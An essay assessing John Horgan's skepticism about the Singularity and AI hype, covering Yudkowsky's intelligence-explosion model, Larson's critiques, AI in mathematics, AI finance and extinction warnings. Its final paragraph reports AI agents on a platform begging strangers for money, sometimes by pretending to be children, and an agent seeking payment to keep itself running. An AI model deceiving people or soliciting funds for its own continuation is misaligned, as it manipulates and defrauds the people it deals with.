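new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Some people will be escapist whether or not machines can become superintelligent. If the chance of finding escapist believers is 90% in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1, so finding them doesn't change the odds that superintelligence is possible. Yudkowsky compares this to a child's fear of goblins in the closet. The belief is childish, but the way to find out whether it's true is to open the closet and look.

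Motives do matter when the evidence is someone's word. If a reader expects to live for centuries only because Kurzweil says so, learning how badly Kurzweil wants to live that long is a good reason to discount what he says. Discounting his word removes the reader's reason to believe the prediction, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong.

The wish to escape death is also too flexible an explanation. It fits Kurzweil, who hopes to live for centuries. But Yudkowsky thinks AI will probably kill everyone unless people do a great deal of difficult work first, and that belief offers little comfort. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, still traces his warnings to "a very human obsession with death". If the same obsession can produce both forecasts, it can't help anyone choose between them. Yudkowsky does share the wish to keep living. He told Horgan that literal immortality "seems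 hard", since living much beyond a few trillion years would require cosmologists to be wrong about the fate of the universe, but that he expects always to want one more day.

Messerly reaches a similar conclusion in his essay for IEET. He says that people can want things that turn out to be true, and that Horgan discredits technological immortality by associating it with the religious kind. He argues that there is no evidence for religious immortality, while technological immortality has a basis in scientific possibilities, as Horgan concedes when he says that cracking the neural code might allow uploading. Messerly concludes that the Singularity is science fiction for now but not pseudoscience. He is right about the distinction, though many possible technologies never arrive. He also says that religious beliefs about immortality rest "exclusively on yearning", which is the kind of diagnosis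 he objects to in Horgan.

Neither reply refutes "Science Cult", because most of it is evidence. Doctors had run hundreds of gene therapy trials without an unqualified success. The United States had spent more than $70 billion on cancer research since 1971, yet the overall cancer death rate had risen until the early 1990s and then fallen only slightly, largely because fewer men smoked. Most of the blind people who tried artificial retinas had seen only spots of light. Regulators have since approved several gene therapies, but these results were a fair reason to doubt that immortality was a few decades away. They have no bearing on whether a machine could improve itself.

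### Explosion or fizzle

Yudkowsky's alternative to psychoanalysis is a simple model of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose an AI becomes able to do the work that people now do in making AI smarter. It finds an improvement of size δ (delta). Now slightly smarter, it finds another of size k × δ, then one of k² × δ, and so on. If k stays constant, the total after n rounds is

δ × (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹)

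Everything depends on whether k is above or below 1. Set δ to 1:

| k | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | About 1,164 | None |

Yudkowsky calls the first outcome a fizzle and the second an explosion. Which one happens depends on facts about algorithms, and nobody can learn those facts by studying the people who hope for or fear an explosion.

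In practice k would probably change as the AI improved. Yudkowsky's explosion requires k to stay above 1 long enough to reach superintelligence, and it might not. The model also doesn't specify how long each round takes. If k is 1.1 but each round takes 10% longer than the one before, the AI improves at a steady rate, without an explosion. There is no agreed unit for measuring an improvement in intelligence either, and Kurzweil's "years of progress" have the same problem.

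Yudkowsky admits the debate isn't simple but thinks some of the evidence is already available. Programmers who kept investing in computer chess did not see diminishing returns once their programs passed the human level. Mutations that bring very little benefit don't spread through a population, so changes to the brain must have stayed beneficial enough to spread while human intelligence evolved. The brain's hardware is also far from any physical limit, since nerve fibers carry signals at around a millionth of the speed of light.

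This is decent evidence that minds can be much smarter than ours. It is weaker evidence about k, because neither the chess programs nor the brain used its new intelligence to redesign itself. People improved the programs, and natural selection improved the brain.

### Yudkowsky is not Kurzweil

Horgan often writes as if Kurzweil stood for the whole idea. He admits in the introduction to the interview that an earlier conversation with Yudkowsky, on Bloggingheads.tv in 2008, went badly because he had assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. This time he asked how the two differed. Besides rejecting brain-copying and human-machine mergers as likely routes to the first superhuman intelligence, Yudkowsky gave these answers:

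- AI is a software problem, so nobody can date it with Moore's law, the trend in computer chips.
- Moore's law may already have broken down in the 2000s.
- A "convergence" of nanotechnology, information technology and biology is not probable, inevitable, well defined or desirable.
- The world changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010, and productivity in developed countries is stagnating.
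- It makes no sense to extend a graph of progress past the point where it predicts smarter-than-human AI, because such an AI would break the graph.
- The only threshold that matters is strong self-improvement, and nobody knows whether it is near or far.
- Good outcomes are not the default.

He had also stopped using the word "Singularity", which he thought had too many incompatible meanings packed into it.

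Horgan might have made several of these criticisms himself. They also leave little basis for the comparison with salvation, since Yudkowsky offers no date and no promise of a happy ending. Torres's comparison with the last judgment still fits, but it is no stronger as an argument than the comparison with heaven.

When Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether he had a shot at becoming a superintelligent cyborg, Yudkowsky replied that he didn't want to be a cyborg and wondered why Horgan had added that detail. Each extra detail makes a forecast less likely, even when it makes the story more vivid, because two things together can never be more probable than one of them alone. That counts against Kurzweil's forecast, which has many parts. It also limits what Horgan can achieve by attacking the forecast as a whole, because some parts could be true even if others are false.

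The interview doesn't seem to have changed Horgan's argument. "The Singularity and the Neural Code", his 2016 Scientific American update of the 2008 article, lists the interview as further reading but keeps the old ending almost word for word.

### Malaria nets

In 2008 Horgan said that engineers and scientists should be working on terrorism, nuclear proliferation, overpopulation, poverty, famine, environmental damage, climate change, resource depletion and AIDS rather than on the Singularity. He did not estimate how many engineers and scientists the Singularity had distracted from these problems.

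His worry has some support. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) quotes Thiel as saying that people spend "way too much time thinking about climate change, way too little thinking about AI". The article itself argues that fear of a sudden explosion in machine intelligence distracts people from the harm companies already do with AI, such as surveillance. Grba (2025) argues that speculation about superintelligence and the Singularity influences computer science research, drives practices in the AI industry and stirs political debate.

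Yudkowsky accepts that the money spent on his institute could be wasted. If superintelligence never arrives, or turns out to be easy to control or naturally kind, he says, the institute's work is useless and the money should have bought mosquito nets. In his second scenario, people work hard against malaria and climate change but fail to make AI safe, and it kills the children whom the nets had saved. He thinks the second is more likely, though he gave Horgan no figure. He said his institute's task is to do the research that people thirty years later will desperately wish had begun thirty years earlier.

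This moves the argument back to the forecast. If superintelligence is very unlikely, Horgan is right about the waste, but the waste isn't evidence that it is unlikely. His complaint is more persuasive against Kurzweil's pursuit of immortality than against research meant to prevent a disaster. Messerly adds that cracking the neural code might also help solve most of the other problems. That is optimistic, because war and poverty have causes that more knowledge of the brain wouldn't obviously remove.

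### Horgan's own cosmic computer

Horgan feels the attraction himself. At the start of the 2008 article, when he was 54, he mentioned his gray hair, trick knee and unreliable memory, then wrote, "I would love to believe." In "Science Cult" he says Kurzweil's prophecies are highly entertaining to the part of him that had been thrilled by the prospects for AI almost thirty years before.

In *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?* (2026), Horgan recalls a drug trip in 1981 during which he became an all-powerful cosmic computer at the end of time. After enjoying its power for eons, the computer tries to work out why anything exists, finds that the question has no answer, and goes "bonkers". Horgan had already told the story in *The End of Science*.

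The column starts from *Excession*, a 1996 novel by Iain Banks in which superintelligent spaceships pass the time exploring imaginary mathematical worlds. Horgan then discusses two physicists who thought that minds could go on learning forever, and answers both with "maybe not." Freeman Dyson imagined that our descendants would turn the whole universe into a thinking machine, and wrote that "God is what mind becomes" once it has passed beyond our comprehension. David Deutsch holds that every problem can be solved and that knowledge has no bounds.

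Horgan disagrees with them about what a superintelligence could find out. He is happy to imagine one, but he thinks it would run into the same final mystery as everyone else. Dyson's language is openly religious, and Horgan doesn't count that against him here. He also acknowledges that a hallucination partly shaped his own picture of the limits of knowledge. "I could be wrong," he writes. "Like I said, I was tripping." If a belief's origins could refute it, that would be a problem for *The End of Science* as well.

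## Was Horgan right that AI would not live up to its hype?

Horgan started out as a believer in AI. In 1984 he edited an article for IEEE Spectrum in which the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth forecast that AI would soon do the work of lawyers, doctors, financial experts and other professionals. An AI winter followed, as disappointment with AI reduced funding and interest. In 1998, while researching *The Undiscovered Mind*, Horgan tracked Hayes-Roth down and asked how his predictions had held up. Hayes-Roth laughed and said, "You've got a mean streak."

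Horgan told this story in his December 2020 Scientific American article *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, along with Hayes-Roth's explanation of what had gone wrong. Hayes-Roth said that human minds evolved, and then learned, to deal with dozens of variables at once, whereas an algorithm for a specialized task such as chess is hard to adapt to anything else. He called this "nonrecurrent engineering", meaning that engineers have to start again for each new product.

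His 1984 forecast was wrong about "soon", since people still hire lawyers and doctors 42 years later. But the engineering problem he described in 1998 has largely gone away for work done in words or code. One language model can draft a contract, summarize a medical record and write software, without anyone having to build a separate program for each job.

Horgan's 2020 column covers what AI can do, whether it is profitable, and whether a machine could ever have a mind like ours. These questions need separate answers because a program might solve a hard problem but lose its owner money and not be conscious.

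### Breast cancer and secret code

Horgan's first example of hype was a January 2020 paper in *Nature*, in which a Google Health team reported that its program had outperformed humans in diagnosing breast cancer. That October, a group led by Benjamin Haibe-Kains, a computational genomics researcher, objected that the paper gave too little detail about its methods and code. Haibe-Kains called it "more an advertisement for cool technology" than a reproducible study. Horgan saw the dispute as part of a wider replication crisis, and cited a review in which only 15 percent of AI studies had shared their code.

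This criticism was about the evidence, and a badly documented program may still work, which trials can settle. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI flagged suspicious areas and helped decide whether one radiologist or two should look. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The trial used another company's program, so it doesn't vindicate Google's paper. Finding more cancers also helps patients only if some of those cancers would otherwise have harmed them. The result may not impress Horgan much, since his list of columns includes one from 2023 called "Mammography Screening Is a Failed Experiment".

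His complaint about secrecy still applies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the code or parameters of their strongest models. Some other companies release parameters, which lets outsiders run a model, but usually not everything needed to train it again. Secrecy makes it hard to find out why a system works or whether its developer tested it fairly. It matters less when outsiders can check the output directly, as a mathematician can by going through a machine's proof line by line.

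### Narrow learning and the reported stall

Horgan's claims about progress have held up worst. He cited a report in *Science* that some areas of AI had stopped advancing, including product recommendation and information retrieval. He also cited a study that found no clear gains over ten years in algorithms for improving neural networks. The study covered algorithms for pruning, which removes connections from a network so that it needs less computation. Progress stalled in such areas while it sped up in other parts of AI.

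Horgan's own column contained a better clue. It mentioned GPT-3, an OpenAI program that reads and writes text, because the program had frightened the New York Times columnist Farhad Manjoo, who worried that a machine might one day take his job. Two years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on a successor to GPT-3.

By late 2026, forecasters were discussing an acceleration in AI progress rather than a stall. The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027 because of recent progress in automating AI research. This is only a forecast, and I. J. Good's own predicted date for an ultraintelligent machine passed without one. The post is also a small example of how AI has changed since 2020. Its writer, who is not an expert in machine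 learning, discussed Good's 1964 paper with the AI model Claude and had Claude write the technical appendix.

Horgan also quoted Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the approach behind most current AI. Bengio complained that machines "learn in a very narrow way", need much more data than people do, and "still make stupid mistakes". The complaint about narrow learning is out of date. Developers train language models on trillions of words, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the complaint about data still holds.

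AI models also still make stupid mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already gotten wrong, so it probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general.

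Even rare mistakes matter in long tasks. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out a job on its own in many steps, gets each step right 97% of the time. If the job has 20 steps and nothing catches its errors, the chance of a perfect run is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

or slightly better than a coin toss. Agents nevertheless often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. One reason is that they can run their code, see it fail and try again. They are less dependable at work where nothing tells them they have made a mistake.

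### Larson before and after ChatGPT

Erik Larson, who has founded two AI companies, went further than Bengio. Horgan quoted him as writing that "success with narrow applications gets us not one step closer to general intelligence." Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and solve a wide range of problems as people do. Horgan endorsed Larson's book, *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Mind Matters' *Why Did a Prominent Science Writer Come To Doubt the AI Takeover?* (2021) attributed the endorsement to Horgan's long experience of covering the industry.

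Larson had a point about chess programs, which contributed little to the language models that came later. But predicting the next word in a text also looks like a narrow application, and models trained to do it can also translate, summarize and program.

In October 2023 Horgan invited Larson to speak at Stevens Institute of Technology and wrote up the talk in *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype* (2023). Larson admitted that ChatGPT had surprised him and had overcome hurdles that he had predicted in his book would remain for a while. He had assumed that to hold a real conversation, a program needed abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to its most likely cause. If the street is wet, it has probably rained, but a water tanker may have spilled or a car may have hit a hydrant. Choosing between these explanations takes common sense, which Larson thought engineers would have to program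 in laboriously. ChatGPT's designers instead used induction, having it learn from masses of text how one sequence of words follows another.

Larson still thought that ChatGPT was probably a dead end on the way to general intelligence. He said that because it has no model of the world, it invents causal links between unrelated events and occasionally "becomes a completely insane thing". Nobody can predict which questions will trigger this. He compared fixing the failures one by one to plugging leaks in a boat that should have been watertight.

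Language models have not looked like a "dead end" since. The leading models of 2026 are still language models, with much more training in solving problems, and their developers did not have to write common sense into them by hand. Larson's point about unpredictable failure has held up better. The drop from about 97% to 86% in the Google researchers' exam is the kind of failure he described, though much milder.

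Larson also said that ChatGPT was "basically blind" to anything after January 2022 and so had almost no value for reasoning about current events. This criticism was already out of date. Horgan added in a postscript that Microsoft had connected ChatGPT to the Bing search engine in September, before the talk. Horgan reported Larson's concessions prominently, under the heading "ChatGPT is amazing!", but he had gone to a known skeptic for his "no-bullshit take" and did not ask anyone who disagreed.

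### The Death of Proof

Horgan had made much bolder claims about machines in mathematics. In "The Death of Proof", a 1993 cover article for Scientific American, he asked, "Will the great mathematicians of the next century be made of silicon?" The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, summarizes the article's thesis as saying that numerical simulations, machine-generated proofs, probabilistic proofs and graphics were displacing traditional deductive proof. Andrew Wiles had just announced a traditional proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Horgan suggested that the proof might be the "last gasp of a dying culture".

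The article drew one of the largest volumes of angry mail in the magazine's history. Two mathematicians, David Hoffman and Hermann Karcher, retaliated more subtly by jokingly naming a geometric object after him. Numerical computations strongly suggested that the "Horgan surface" existed, but a rigorous proof showed that it didn't, which made it a counterexample to trusting computers over proofs.

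In 2019 Horgan asked several experts how his thesis had fared and published their answers in *Okay, Maybe Proofs Aren't Dying After All*. Aaronson listed major traditional proofs since 1993, including that of the Poincaré conjecture. He credited computers with some successes, such as the proof of the Robbins conjecture in algebra, which William McCune found with a program in 1996. The proof was half a page long, but its substitutions were so strange that no human had found them in 60 years. Aaronson said people were nevertheless still "in the driver's seat". Peter Woit, a mathematician and physicist, saw no evidence that software was any closer than in 1993 to competing with the best human experts. The mathematician Karl Dahlke compared computers to a cherry picker that lifts people into the upper branches, where they still have to pick the fruit by hand.

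These were reasonable descriptions of 2019 but poor guides to the next seven years. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. The Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods* mentions an Anthropic employee's announcement of a proof produced with Claude's help, alongside "months of AI achievements in math". Even though a person was involved, such a proof is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines can do only narrow, routine work.

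Horgan's critics were right that proof would survive. AI systems now write proofs, and programs such as Lean can check every step of one, so computers have made mathematics more rigorous, although he expected the opposite. His question about silicon mathematicians has held up far better than the article's title. Harris (2021) points out in *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?* that more than one prominent mathematician has also predicted that machines will replace people in creating proofs as well as verifying them. Paul Cohen was saying so in the 1970s, which enraged his colleague Reuben Hersh.

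Horgan noticed the change early. In 2019, Aaronson told him that computers might someday take over all mathematical research, but that by then they might also be able to replace people at "music and science journalism and everything else". Horgan took this as a joke, but in *Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?* (2023), he wrote that after ChatGPT it seemed like a prophecy, and that machines were "already replacing human mathematicians". This last claim was premature, since his main example was Lean, which at the time mostly checked proofs people had written. He pictured the future of mathematics as a car factory where robots do the heavy labor, a few technicians monitor them, and the owners get richer.

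Within three years, Horgan had underestimated AI in general and, to a lesser degree, overestimated what it had already achieved in mathematics.

### Returns and motives

His doubts about AI's economic impact remain more plausible. In 2020 he cited the technology analyst Jeffrey Funk, who had examined 40 AI start-ups and judged many of them much less valuable to society than the hype suggested. Funk expected AI to disrupt companies, workers and the economy far less than others were predicting. He studied companies that predate ChatGPT, so his results are weak evidence about general-purpose models. Horgan also quoted a competing forecast from Price Waterhouse, which can't be judged yet, that AI would add more than $15 trillion to the world's output by 2030.

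Customers now pay for AI, although Larson said in 2023 that it was "not causing a major splash in the business world". In *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times as high as a year earlier. But the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. In November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the financial system, according to Reuters, and called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

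Gary Marcus, another AI entrepreneur Horgan quoted in 2020, had warned that a new AI winter might begin if investors and the public realized that AI had been oversold. His examples were chatbots, autonomous cars, diagnostic programs and fake-news detectors. Chatbots have since improved greatly, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, though years later than companies had promised. Six years on, there has been no AI winter, and spending has grown enormously. If funding does collapse, the cause may be the cost of AI more than any failure to work. Similarly, railways transformed Britain even though many people who bought railway shares in the 1840s lost their money.

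Horgan distrusts the AI industry's warnings as much as its promises. Musk had said in 2018 that superintelligent AI was "the single biggest existential crisis that we face". Horgan asked, "Really? Worse than climate change?" He suspected that Musk, who had invested in AI, was promoting it with "over-the-top fearmongering". In June 2023, Horgan compared AI executives to the mobsters in the television series *The Sopranos*. Jarvis (2026), in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, similarly accuses AI leaders of warning that their own technology could doom humankind and then, illogically, offering this as a reason to give them "unfettered control over it".

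This theory has trouble explaining who gives the warnings. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have spoken of extinction, as it predicts. But if such talk sold products, the heads of the largest technology companies would have reason to do the same, and most of them dismissed the danger and talked about the benefits after ChatGPT came out. People with no AI to sell also give warnings, which could be mistaken but aren't advertising. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article for the left-wing magazine The Nation, urges readers to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively". Bengio, whom Horgan had quoted on how limited AI was, has become one of the best-known scientists warning about its dangers.

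### "Mere machines"

Horgan ended the 2020 column with what he called a paradox. He wrote that machines are becoming "undeniably smarter" and yet "will never equal, let alone surpass, our intelligence", and that they will always remain "mere machines". He added, "That's my guess, and my hope."

His reason was that our minds "remain as mysterious as ever". This is his old argument from the unsolved neural code, and it has the same weakness, since engineers built language models without solving that mystery. He also went further than he had in 2008, when he still expected a conscious machine eventually.

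Whether machines can equal our intelligence is partly a question about performance, and the evidence against "never" has grown since 2020. But "mere machines" may be a claim about consciousness or understanding, which no exam or mathematical proof can test. Horgan relied on this difference in his 2023 column on mathematics, where he described the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a manual that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those he receives. From outside he seems to understand the language, but he doesn't, and Searle thought the same was true of computers.

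Horgan applied Searle's Chinese room to scientists, writing that the more they rely on machines to do their work, the more they resemble the man in the room. He imagined an AI that finds the long-sought unified theory of physics, which not even the brilliant string theorist Edward Witten can understand. This worry assumes that AI succeeds. Even if Searle is right, his argument doesn't limit how good the room's answers can be.

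Horgan's recent columns express dislike of AI more than doubt about what it can do. In February 2026 he imagined a "superintelligent cyborg jellyfish" that might work out why anything exists, though he doubted it would. The next month he published "I Hate AI!" That September, in *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life* (2026), he wrote that AI "freaks me out" and described an email from an AI agent called Wren.

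The email was about two new papers in *Nature* that disagreed over whether science is becoming less disruptive, a question close to the thesis of *The End of Science*. Wren summarized both sides, noted that it had read only the text outside the paywall, and declined to say who was right. It offered to write a fuller brief for $30. Horgan was impressed, especially by "the emphasis on fact-checking", and asked who would get the money. Wren replied that it had no employer and that the $30 would pay for the computing that kept it running. Horgan then looked up iLands, the platform Wren ran on, and found a Futurism article about iLands agents that beg strangers for $20, sometimes by pretending to be children.
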